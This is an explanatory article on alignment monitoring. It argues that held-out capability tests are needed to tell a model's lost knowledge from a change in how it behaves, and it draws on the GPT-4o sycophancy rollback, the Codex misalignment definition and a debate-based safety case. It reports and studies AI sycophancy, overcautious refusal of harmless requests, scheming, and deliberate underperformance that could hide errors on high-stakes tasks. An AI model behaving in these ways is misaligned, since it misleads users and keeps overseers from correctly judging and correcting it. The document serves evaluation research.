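# Held-out capability tests in alignment monitoring: telling lost ability from changed behaviour

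## What a falling alignment score can mean

Alignment monitoring is the repeated testing of successive versions of an AI model for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. Evaluators give each version the same tests and compare the scores. Many of these tests also require some skill or knowledge, so a later version may score worse either because it has become less inclined to behave as its developers intended or because it has lost that skill or knowledge.

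To tell lost ability from changed behaviour, evaluators run a second set of tasks alongside the alignment tests. These tasks have checkable answers and are held out, meaning that developers don't use them to train, tune or choose between candidate models. They measure capability, which is what a model can do when it has a fair chance and is trying. Disposition is what a model tends to do with the capabilities it has. A change in alignment is a change in disposition, but a lower score on an alignment test may or may not reflect such a change.

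### Why one version differs from the next

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and writes a continuation. What it writes depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. First, in pre-training, developers train the network for weeks or months on an immense body of examples, which gives it broad information and a grasp of context. Post-training then shapes the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

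This work produces many versions of a model. A version may be a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), a fine-tuned copy, or a public release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company's versions come about. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each combined smaller adjustments that staff had often tested individually. The update of April 25, 2025 included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) in check. The new version validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. The results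 of its standard tests had generally looked good before the launch, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had no sycophancy score that could have fallen.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after public release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that a test result stays valid until the next update because users get the same model that the evaluators tested. Some developers have made the interval between updates much shorter. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its Composer model on live interactions with users, runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites to look for regressions, and can repeat the cycle in about five hours. Each of those checkpoints is still fixed and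 tested. The Oxford paper is mainly concerned with models whose weights would change continuously while they serve users. It judges this to be some way off for the most advanced models, but if it happened, a test result would become outdated without a new release to show when.

According to the same piece, a model's knowledge and its safety training sit in the same weights with no barrier between them, so any kind of update aimed at one can disturb the other. An evaluator who knows only that a developer has retrained a model therefore cannot tell which of the two has changed.

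A model can also behave differently when its weights have not changed. Most products place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's input. In April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing found no regressions, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, instructing the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that a broader set of evaluations later included one on which the line lowered two models' scores by 3%, and the company removed it. The report traces other complaints to a lower default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, and to a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive.

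An alignment score can also fall because of a fault in the software that runs the model for its users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September of that year. Anyone who tested Claude through the affected product while it was degraded could have recorded a decline and blamed it on training. Evaluators therefore need to record the instructions, settings and serving software as well as the model's name.

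### Alignment tests, capability tests and their scoring

An alignment test puts a model in a situation where it could behave badly and records how often it does. Some test for sycophancy, which *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) defines in the usual way, as fitting an answer to what the user believes or seems to believe, even when the belief is false or makes no sense. The paper describes two common designs. Early tests put a false premise into the request and measured how often the model went along with it. Later ones let the model answer first and then have the user push back. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one such benchmark, cites earlier work in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped the answer in 46% of cases, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Other alignment tests look for more alarming tendencies, such as scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers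 did not intend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators examine checkpoints during training for such tendencies and track how they change.

A capability test measures whether the model can do a task, such as solving a sum, repairing a program or recalling a fact. It is designed to give the model no reason to do less than its best, and the tasks usually have definite right answers.

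Three scoring methods cover most tests of both kinds, and the EMERGE benchmark uses all three. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* to study models that start to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The simplest method is exact match, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one, as EMERGE does for school-level arithmetic problems. Rule-based checkers suit tasks where many replies would be acceptable but a program can still verify what matters, such as whether a reply keeps to the length the user asked for. EMERGE uses them to test instruction following.

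Neither method works for a paragraph of free text that might be deceptive or abusive. Evaluators usually give such text to another language model, the judge, with a written rubric. Domingues and colleagues have their judges rate each response from 0, the strongest display of the bad behaviour, to 100, full alignment, and count anything below 30 as misaligned. They use two judges from different model families and average the changes measured with each.

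Judges make it possible to test behaviour at scale, but changing the judge can change the score even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical model responses using different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a complaint from other researchers that nobody has checked the typical sycophancy judge against human perception of sycophancy. The wording of the questions also matters. The same paper cites a finding that formatting changes that preserve meaning can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A comparison between model versions is worth little unless both are tested with the same questions, judge and thresholds.

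Evaluators can score an alignment test by exact match, without a judge, when the behaviour being tested shows up as a wrong answer to a factual question. They still face the harder problem of telling whether a falling score means the model has lost the ability to answer correctly or has changed its behaviour.

### A drop from 80% to 68%

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 factual questions, and with each one the user insists on a specific wrong answer. Each question has one correct answer, and a program scores the replies by exact match. The model answers 800 correctly (80%). After the developer fine-tunes it, it answers 680 correctly (68%). The questions, wording, system prompt and serving software are the same both times.

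The figures are invented, but models lose accuracy on this scale when users mislead them. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students who ask a model for help. Without a suggestion from the student, accuracy ranged from 68% for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models tested, to 84% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When the student mentioned a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 15%, with the largest loss in the smallest model. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), false pressure lowered the accuracy of all six models tested, by 6.3 points on average. Both papers compare one model with and without pressure. The running example is ambiguous because it compares two versions that are both under pressure.

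The score may have dropped because the later version abandons more of its correct answers when the user objects, even though its initial answers are right about as often as its predecessor's. This would be a change in disposition, and a developer would look for its cause in what the fine-tuning rewarded.

The score can also fall because the later version has lost knowledge. Fine-tuning can overwrite what a network learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and Gupta and colleagues complain that research on misalignment after fine-tuning seldom controls for it thoroughly. A model that no longer has the right answer may well repeat a user's false claim. The score would then fall even though the later version was no more inclined to defer to users than the earlier one.

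Some arithmetic shows why the score cannot settle the matter. Say that the earlier version would get 900 of the questions right with nobody interfering, and that it keeps eight out of every nine of those answers under pressure. That gives 800. The later version arrives at 680 if it still has all 900 answers and keeps roughly three in four. It also arrives at 680 if it has only 765 answers and keeps eight in nine, exactly as before. In symbols, if *k* is the share of questions that the model can answer and *h* is the share of those answers that it holds on to, then

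score under pressure = *k* × *h*

and the test reports only the product. Any number of mixed cases, with a little forgetting and a little more pliability, give 68% as well. (The formula leaves out the occasions when pressure jolts a model from a wrong answer to the right one. These do happen: in *Agentic Scaffolding*, a model that changed its answer was about three times as likely to abandon a correct answer as to stumble onto one.) Nor would it help much to read through the 120 additional failures. In either case most of them would probably look alike, with the model repeating what the user had said.

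Real models show both patterns. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) tested three models in six languages. They also recorded each model's answers without pressure, so they could sort the changes of answer by whether the first answer had been right. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, appeared about equally sycophantic on two sets of questions, changing its answer in about 50% of trials on one and about 52% on the other. On the first set, slightly more than half of the changes started from a wrong answer, while on the second, more than half started from a right one. For Llama 3.1 8B, nearly two thirds of the changes on the first set started from a wrong answer. Pokharel and Agrawal conclude that a model like Llama needs more competence, while one that mostly abandons right answers needs more resistance to pressure.

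Those comparisons are between models and sets of questions, whereas monitoring compares a model with earlier versions of itself. The evidence for that kind of comparison is more limited but consistent with the other results. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, and Ministral-3-14B had both the largest rise in misalignment and the largest drop on their capability tests, an average of 6.67 percentage points. They accept that lost ability may explain part of its apparent misalignment.

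A held-out capability set gives the evaluator a second score, from tasks where no user is pressing for a wrong answer. If that score holds steady while the score under pressure falls, forgetting is a less likely explanation, at least for the kinds of knowledge the set covers. If both scores fall, the evaluator cannot yet attribute the drop under pressure to a change in disposition. The tasks have to stay out of training because practice on them could keep the score high while the model lost knowledge elsewhere.

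## Being unable to answer and not answering

In the 1,000-question example, the later version got 320 questions wrong. To sort these wrong answers by cause, an evaluator needs to define what it means for a model to be able to give an answer it did not give.

In 2021, OpenAI researchers offered a way to test for alignment in an appendix to the paper that introduced Codex, a model that writes program code. They started from the informal idea that a model is aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. Because it is unclear in what sense a language model intends anything, they looked for conditions that an experiment could check.

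### The Codex definition

The researchers define capability first. A model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even if that capacity is latent and doesn't show in ordinary use. Either of two conditions is enough to establish this:

- Someone can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than pre-training used, by altering its internals, or by some other technique that draws on abilities already present and adds no new ones.
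- The model is capable of a second task, and it has to do the first task in order to do the second.

They then call a model intent misaligned if it outputs B in some case where the user would prefer A, and two further things are true:

- (a) the model is capable of outputting A;
- (b) the model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Condition (b), that the model can tell which output the user wants, is easy to overlook. Suppose a user asks for a short summary, meaning 50 words, and gets 300. The model may be able to write 50 words but have no way of knowing that this user meant 50. Under the Codex definition, that is not misalignment. A model may give a bad output because it can't produce the better one or because it can't tell that the user wants the better one. The bad output is a matter of disposition only if the model can do both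 and produces the worse one anyway.

In the running example, assume that the user wants the truth despite insisting on a falsehood, and that the model can tell. The earlier version could answer 900 questions and got 800 right under pressure, so by the definition 100 of its errors were inability and 100 were misalignment. If the later version has only become more pliable, it still can't answer 100 questions, and it abandons 220 correct answers it could have given. If it has only forgotten things, it can't answer 235 and abandons 85. In that case, the number of misaligned answers falls from 100 to 85, although the model is exactly as pliable as before. An evaluator who only counted misaligned answers would report an improvement, so the count has to be divided by the number of questions the model can answer.

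The conditions for capability are sufficient, but the researchers do not claim that they are necessary. One success shows that a model can do a task, whereas a hundred failures do not rule out that a better prompt would have worked. A claim of inability is therefore always harder to defend than a claim of ability. The researchers conceded in a footnote that the definition has problems they had no room to discuss.

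### Bugs in the prompt

They tested the definition on 158 programming problems, each with a written description, a reference solution and tests that check whether a program works. For 30 of the problems they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, so that the code would usually run but give a wrong result. They then gave Codex all 158 problems, using prompts that began with three examples with correct solutions, three examples with buggy solutions, or no examples. The problem under test never appeared among its own examples. Some prompts also contained an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

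Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the difference grew with model size. The instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap. This is roughly what one would expect, because Codex was trained to continue text as its training data would, and careless code is most likely to be followed by more careless code.

The case for calling this misalignment is stronger on condition (a) than on (b). Codex wrote better code after clean examples, which is direct evidence that it was able to. For (b), the researchers assumed that it would be easy to fine-tune the model to detect an instruction asking for correct code. That is plausible, but they did not report testing it.

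They also considered a rival explanation, that the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that the model could no longer write good code after reading them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the training data came from GitHub, which contains plenty of poor code, and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. The same difficulty affects any test that compares a model's answers with and without some disturbance. A model may state a fact correctly when asked directly, yet be unable to retrieve it in the middle of a long argument with a user. Whether that model "can" answer depends on whether the argument counts as part of the task.

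### Barnes's proposal, and capability seen from outside

In *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on the definition, offered funding and advice to researchers who would build on it by measuring misalignment in existing models. One experiment she suggested was to give a model the same trivia test twice, once with common misconceptions in the prompt and once with the correct answers, and compare its accuracy.

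Barnes thought a model's overall alignment was too hard to measure, so her *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models* suggests counting only the obvious cases of misalignment. Human labellers would read a model's outputs and mark those where it was plainly not doing as well as it could. To do this they would need to know what the model can do, so experienced researchers would supply lists. Barnes expected the largest models of the time to be able to spell English almost perfectly, say "I don't know", and tell common misconceptions from the right answers to well-known questions. She did not expect them to manage mental arithmetic beyond a few digits or to know obscure facts. Such lists go out of date quickly as models improve, and the proposal also suggests developing benchmarks for the capabilities that labellers most often need to know about.

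Many outputs would remain unclear, so the result would be a range. If labellers found 10% of outputs clearly misaligned, 70% clearly aligned and 20% impossible to judge, the true rate would lie between 10% and 30%. Barnes hoped better instructions would shrink the unclear share until someone could guarantee, for instance, that fewer than 2% of a model's outputs were obviously misaligned. The field has not yet reached the point of giving such guarantees. In 2025, Anthropic still listed measuring alignment as an open research problem and described its own measures as relatively surface-level.

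Readers of the call raised two objections to the definition. One concerned the second route to capability, in which a model counts as capable of a task because it can do another task that requires it. Adding three-digit numbers seems to require adding single digits, so a model that does the first should be capable of the second. But an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs doesn't know how the model gets its three-digit sums. The model may compute something larger that contains the single-digit sums, without being able to separate them out and state them. The objector concluded that the second route is useless without detailed knowledge of the model's internals, and that prompting or fine-tuning should normally be able to bring out an ability the model really has.

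Barnes agreed that the definition needs some assumptions about what goes on inside a model, but she was less sure that prompting and fine-tuning would always succeed. The part of a network that works something out might feed into its plans without feeding into its output, much as people act on knowledge they can't put into words. If so, a model could use a fact that no amount of questioning would get out of it. The objector replied that failed prompting would still be some evidence of inability, and that success on related tasks would be good evidence of capability, though not proof. That is about as much as one can ask for in monitoring, but it means "the model can't do this" should always be read as "these methods didn't get the model to do it".

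The other objection concerned the word "prefer". A user also wants code to be short, clear and free of profanity, and prefers working code to buggy code only if everything else is equal. Failing on one of these counts does not prove that the model could have done better overall. Barnes accepted this but doubted that it would often change the verdict. The problem mostly disappears for factual questions with one right answer, so evaluators have good reason to start with them.

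### Five hard cases

Sycophancy is the easiest to classify. One of Barnes's signs of obvious misalignment is a wrong answer from a model that demonstrably knows the right one in another context. If a model names the correct capital when asked plainly and the wrong one when the user insists on it, condition (a) is satisfied. The user's preference is less certain, because some people like to be agreed with and would give a thumbs-up to a falsehood that flatters them. Barnes's proposal avoids this problem by judging the model against a specification that combines the developer's wishes with the user's. Anyone who designs a test that treats the correct answer as the preferred one is making the same kind of choice and should state it.

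A hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, can count as inability or as misalignment, depending on which answer is taken to be better. Suppose a model invents a birth date for a minor poet. If A is the true date, the model may never have learned it, and the failure is one of ability. If A is "I don't know", almost any current model can produce those words, and the invention looks like misalignment. Condition (b) then requires that the model can tell which dates it knows, so Barnes restricts this criterion to cases where the model should know that it is uncertain. A model that has forgotten a fact and starts to invent one has lost ability by the first standard and may also be misbehaving by the second. Evaluators have to decide which standard they are using before they compare versions.

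When a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process, it usually could have helped, and rewording the request will often show this. It is less clear whether the model could recognise that the request was harmless, which can be tested by asking it to classify the same request. If it classifies the request as harmless, it could recognise this and refused anyway. If it labels the request dangerous, it has made an error of judgement, and training it to be more willing would be the wrong remedy.

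The Codex definition does not account for harmful requests. Someone who asks for instructions to build a weapon wants to get them, so under a literal reading, a model is misaligned if it understands the request, could fulfil it and declines. Barnes's specification avoids this by ranking what the user wants below a list of things the model should not help with. For requests on that list, declining is the aligned response, and a model that lacks the knowledge to help looks as safe as one that has it and refuses.

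An answer that a model gives only under another prompt still counts as within its capability, provided the new prompt doesn't give the answer away. Under Barnes's test, the rewording should add no information about the task, so that it wouldn't help a human do better. For example, the new prompt can recast a question as a sentence to complete, but it can't add a hint.

The definition is vaguest when a model gives an answer again only after further training. The model counts as having the ability if the fine-tuning used far less data than pre-training. But pre-training uses so much data that nearly any fine-tuning would qualify, including fine-tuning that teaches the answer from scratch. Barnes admitted in the discussion of her call that she had no precise criterion for when fine-tuning is small enough to reveal knowledge without adding it.

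### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, some news reports presented a change in ChatGPT's behaviour as a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test used 500 questions about whether a given number is prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, there were several headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and some reports declared that it was. Zou told the magazine that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model is getting better or worse.

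All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed this and tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes. They left out any with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

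A little algebra shows how this produces a collapse on paper. Let *p* be the share of numbers that a model calls prime, whatever the number is. Its score on a test made up entirely of primes is *p*, and on a test made up entirely of composites it is 1 − *p*. On a test with equal numbers of each,

score = ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

for every value of *p*. A model that guesses "prime" 97.6% of the time and one that guesses it 2.4% of the time are equally bad at the task. They differ only in their default answer.

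The March version's longer replies made it look more competent. In one reply that Narayanan and Kapoor reproduce, the model lists the primes it would have to divide 19,997 by, states that none of them divides it, and concludes that the number is prime. The list is right, but the reply contains no division. By June the model had stopped writing out steps even when told to, and the average reply had shrunk from 821 characters to about 4. This was a real change in how it followed instructions, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that it made little difference to the result, because the model did not carry out the check even when it wrote out steps.

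The study's programming test raises the same issue. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that the judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%. Chen and colleagues suggested that this happened because the June version put quotation marks around its code, which stopped the program from running, although the prompt asked for the code only. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the study did not check whether the code between the marks was correct. Removing the marks and resubmitting the code would have shown whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming or only worse at following a formatting request.

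Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more generally that a model's capabilities should stay about the same between versions. Chatbots get their capabilities from pre-training, which is so expensive that developers don't repeat it for an existing model, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mostly changes behaviour. This is too strong as a general rule, since fine-tuning can also cause forgetting. In the dispute over GPT-4, the argument rests on the results for composite numbers. They support the fairly narrow conclusion that neither version could test for primes under that prompt, so the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% was not evidence that the model had lost an ability.

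Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the difference between lost ability and changed behaviour may be no comfort to users. Software that broke in June because of the extra quotation marks was still broken, whether or not the model had lost any ability.

### When only the number of errors matters

A safety argument might not need this distinction if errors do the same damage whatever their cause. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has outlined an argument that doesn't use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a somewhat superhuman AI research agent is safe to use inside the company. It defines honesty as outputting correct answers, so a wrong answer counts against the agent whether the agent didn't know better or meant to deceive.

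The developer would train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The hope is that correct answers are the winning strategy, so that after enough training the agent errs in at most a small fraction of cases. Continued training during use is meant to keep that fraction below a fixed limit, *ε*. Buhl and colleagues then treat every remaining error as if a hostile and highly competent system had chosen it.

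Whether the agent is safe then depends on how many errors it takes to do serious harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent takes 2,000 actions during a research project and that 0.5% of them, or ten, are bad. If it would take 50 bad actions to slip a false result past the checks, the project is safe, and nobody needs to know why the ten went wrong. The sketch makes this more plausible by confining the agent to a data centre with no outside connection and resetting it after each project, so that errors can't build up across projects. Buhl and colleagues call such a setting low-stakes. More formally, if *ρ* is the most harm a single decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions before the next retraining, then *ρk* must be small compared with everything at stake.

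Their definition is sensible for that purpose. The developer doesn't have to answer a question about the inside of the model that may have no clear answer, and because the definition assumes the worst about each error, it doesn't underrate a deceptive model. It is much less useful for repairing a model. In the running example, the error rate rose from 20% to 32%. A developer with a limit of 25% would know that the new version had failed, but not whether to restore lost knowledge or change what the training rewards.

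Buhl and colleagues say their argument also fails where one bad action is enough to cause a disaster, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be used in such settings. With 2,000 actions, even an error rate of 0.5% makes disaster close to certain on the worst-case assumption, and retraining can't help because it comes after the harm. The kind of errors that remain matters a great deal in these settings. A model that errs from ignorance will go wrong wherever it lacks knowledge, whether or not the task is important, but one that errs by disposition could have the same overall error rate while behaving well on thousands of routine tasks and badly on the few important ones. Buhl and colleagues hope that the errors left after training would tend to be harmless, but they are far from confident of it. Even in low-stakes settings, their limit on errors holds only if the model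 did not deliberately underperform during training, which is a condition on the gap between what the model could do and what it did.

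## The argument for testing capability beside alignment

A second set of tests costs a developer time and computing power, and it is fair to ask why the alignment tests aren't enough by themselves. The argument for the extra work has four premises:

1. Scores on alignment tests depend partly on capability.
2. The changes a model goes through between versions can alter its capability.
3. Lost capability and changed disposition call for different responses.
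4. Evaluators can measure capability separately.

If all four premises are true, an evaluator needs a capability score to interpret an alignment score, and can get one. People have raised reasonable objections to each premise, and the fourth is the hardest to defend.

### Alignment scores depend partly on capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether well-known safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They took 26 chat models and twelve capability benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, among other things. After putting all the benchmarks on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. If *B* is the table of rescaled results, with one row per model, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, then

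capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, because a model that did well on one capability benchmark tended to do well on the rest.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. For comparison, the correlation between two capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%.

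About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, and 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. An ordinary gain in ability can therefore be presented as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

For other benchmarks the correlation was strongly negative. WMDP tests knowledge that would help someone make weapons or attack computer systems, and its three parts had correlations between −81.1% and −87.5%. This is unsurprising because models that know less get a higher score. Sycophancy had a correlation of −66.8%, so the more capable models of the time were more inclined to repeat the user's preferred answer.

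Lost ability can therefore raise or lower an alignment score. A model that forgets things will tend to look less truthful and also less dangerous, even though its disposition has not changed.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, gives an example of a weak model that appeared safe. The study ran four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the four, AgentHarm, asks the agent to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Among 18 models, the safest on this benchmark was Llama 3.1 8B, which also had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AgentHarm's main score is based on how much of each harmful task the agent completes and doesn't count refusals separately, so an agent that tries and fails can get the same score as one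 that refuses. Inability can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral Nemo, which had the lowest GPQA score, was among the less safe models.

With a score of this kind, a change in disposition can go unnoticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent can complete 80% of the harmful tasks and is willing to attempt a quarter of them. If its willingness doesn't depend on a task's difficulty, it completes 20%. After an update it can complete only 50% but is willing to attempt 40%, so its score is still 20%. An evaluator who tests capability only when the score drops would not test it here, and would miss the agent's increased willingness to attempt harmful tasks.

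One can object that correlations between different models are weak evidence of what happens to a single model. The models that Ren and colleagues compared differed in size, age and post-training as well as in ability, and any of these could have affected their safety scores. Correlations from small groups of models are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues at first saw what looked like a trade-off between scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

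There is also evidence that capability explains less in newer models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large collection of alignment tests. The first principal component accounted for 28.2% of the variation. The method picks this component to account for as much variation as any single factor can, so general capability can explain at most that share. The models all come from one company and are probably more alike than the 26 in the earlier study, but the tests evidently measured a good deal besides ability.

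None of this refutes the premise, which says only that scores depend *partly* on capability. For some tests the dependence follows from the way the score is calculated, and no comparison between models is needed to show it. Calibration is an example. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident, which is a form of honesty about its own uncertainty. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If *c* is the confidence and *a* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

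Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. Take a model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its first term is 0 and its second is 0.9 × 0.1, so its Brier score is 0.09. If it then loses some of its knowledge, is right 70% of the time, and states 70% confidence, its score rises to 0.21, even though it reports its uncertainty as accurately as before. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. A measure built from the first term alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

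### Updates can alter capability

Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning that EMERGE measures, can easily overlook this possibility. Gupta and colleagues argue that such research seldom controls thoroughly for forgetting. They add that fine-tuning may also weaken a model's earlier safety training without giving it any new malicious character. Some studies do check for lost capability, and the original study reported that scores on certain standard benchmarks didn't fall much, but few have tested a wider range of abilities.

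Gupta and colleagues also tested whether training data with no malicious or deceptive content could produce the same symptoms, repeating two experiments that other researchers had published informally. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in areas such as art, music and architecture. They fine-tuned another on 200 ordinary questions and correct answers involving excrement, such as manure or medical stool samples. They then asked each copy eight open-ended questions 150 times and had a judge model rate the 1,200 answers from each for coherence and alignment.

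The copy trained on unpopular tastes gave 918 coherent answers, and the judge rated 54 of them (5.88%) as misaligned. The other copy gave 1,039 coherent answers, of which 47 (4.52%) were rated misaligned. Earlier researchers had reported 4.01% for models fine-tuned on deliberately bad code. The rates depend heavily on the choice of judge, so the comparison is rough. Even so, researchers who find 5% misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning can't assume that the harmful content caused all of them.

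The first copy also gave 282 incoherent answers (23.5% of its answers), and the second gave 161 (13.4%). Without the same count for the original model, we can't tell whether fine-tuning caused them, but they are at least a reason to suspect damage. Gupta and colleagues accept that their experiment can't distinguish lost capability from weakened safety training or a changed persona. Testing each copy's capability before and after fine-tuning would have narrowed the possibilities. Domingues and colleagues tested capability and found losses in some of their eight models.

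A sceptic could reply that these are small models and crude fine-tuning jobs, and that a competent developer can change a model's behaviour without damaging its abilities. The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues support this. They continued training an OpenAI model by reinforcement learning and devoted 5% of the data to conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. For comparison, they trained another copy with the same amount of computing power on the standard mixture alone. The copy trained on the traits did at least as well on every capability test they ran:

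| Test | What it covers | Standard training | With trait training | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | Keeping to instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

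This is good evidence that training for alignment needn't reduce capability, but weaker evidence that nothing was lost. The table compares two copies after training, so it would not reveal an ability that both had lost. The last interval is also wide enough to include a loss of 3.5 points in instruction following.

Capability tests are also worth running when alignment scores rise, because greater ability can raise an alignment score just as lost ability can lower it. The copy with trait training did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, with an average improvement of 9.1 points over all 53, but it had also become better at science and programming. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that the improvement on health tests was especially large for factual accuracy and the avoidance of errors. They also trained another copy on the same conversations while rewarding general helpfulness, and it showed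 no significant improvement on ten representative alignment and health tests. The rewards for the traits therefore probably mattered, but this comparison doesn't settle how much of the improvement came from greater ability.

More refusals could also explain the improvement. The share of refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where neither copy refused, and the copy with trait training still did better on 19 of 20 tests. A knowledge or programming test would not have shown the extra refusals.

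The premise is only that an update *can* alter capability. Jagadeesh and colleagues know that their update did no visible harm because they ran the capability tests, and their result doesn't guarantee the same for the next update.

### Lost skill and changed behaviour need different remedies

OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o and the infrastructure faults at Anthropic, both 2025 incidents mentioned earlier, show how different the remedies can be.

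The standard tests that had reassured OpenAI before the GPT-4o update covered mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. A small group of ordinary users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had become worse at mathematics or programming, so the capability tests hadn't failed, but the company had no launch test for the behaviour that had changed.

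On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The longer-term remedies all targeted behaviour. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even where it could not measure them perfectly.

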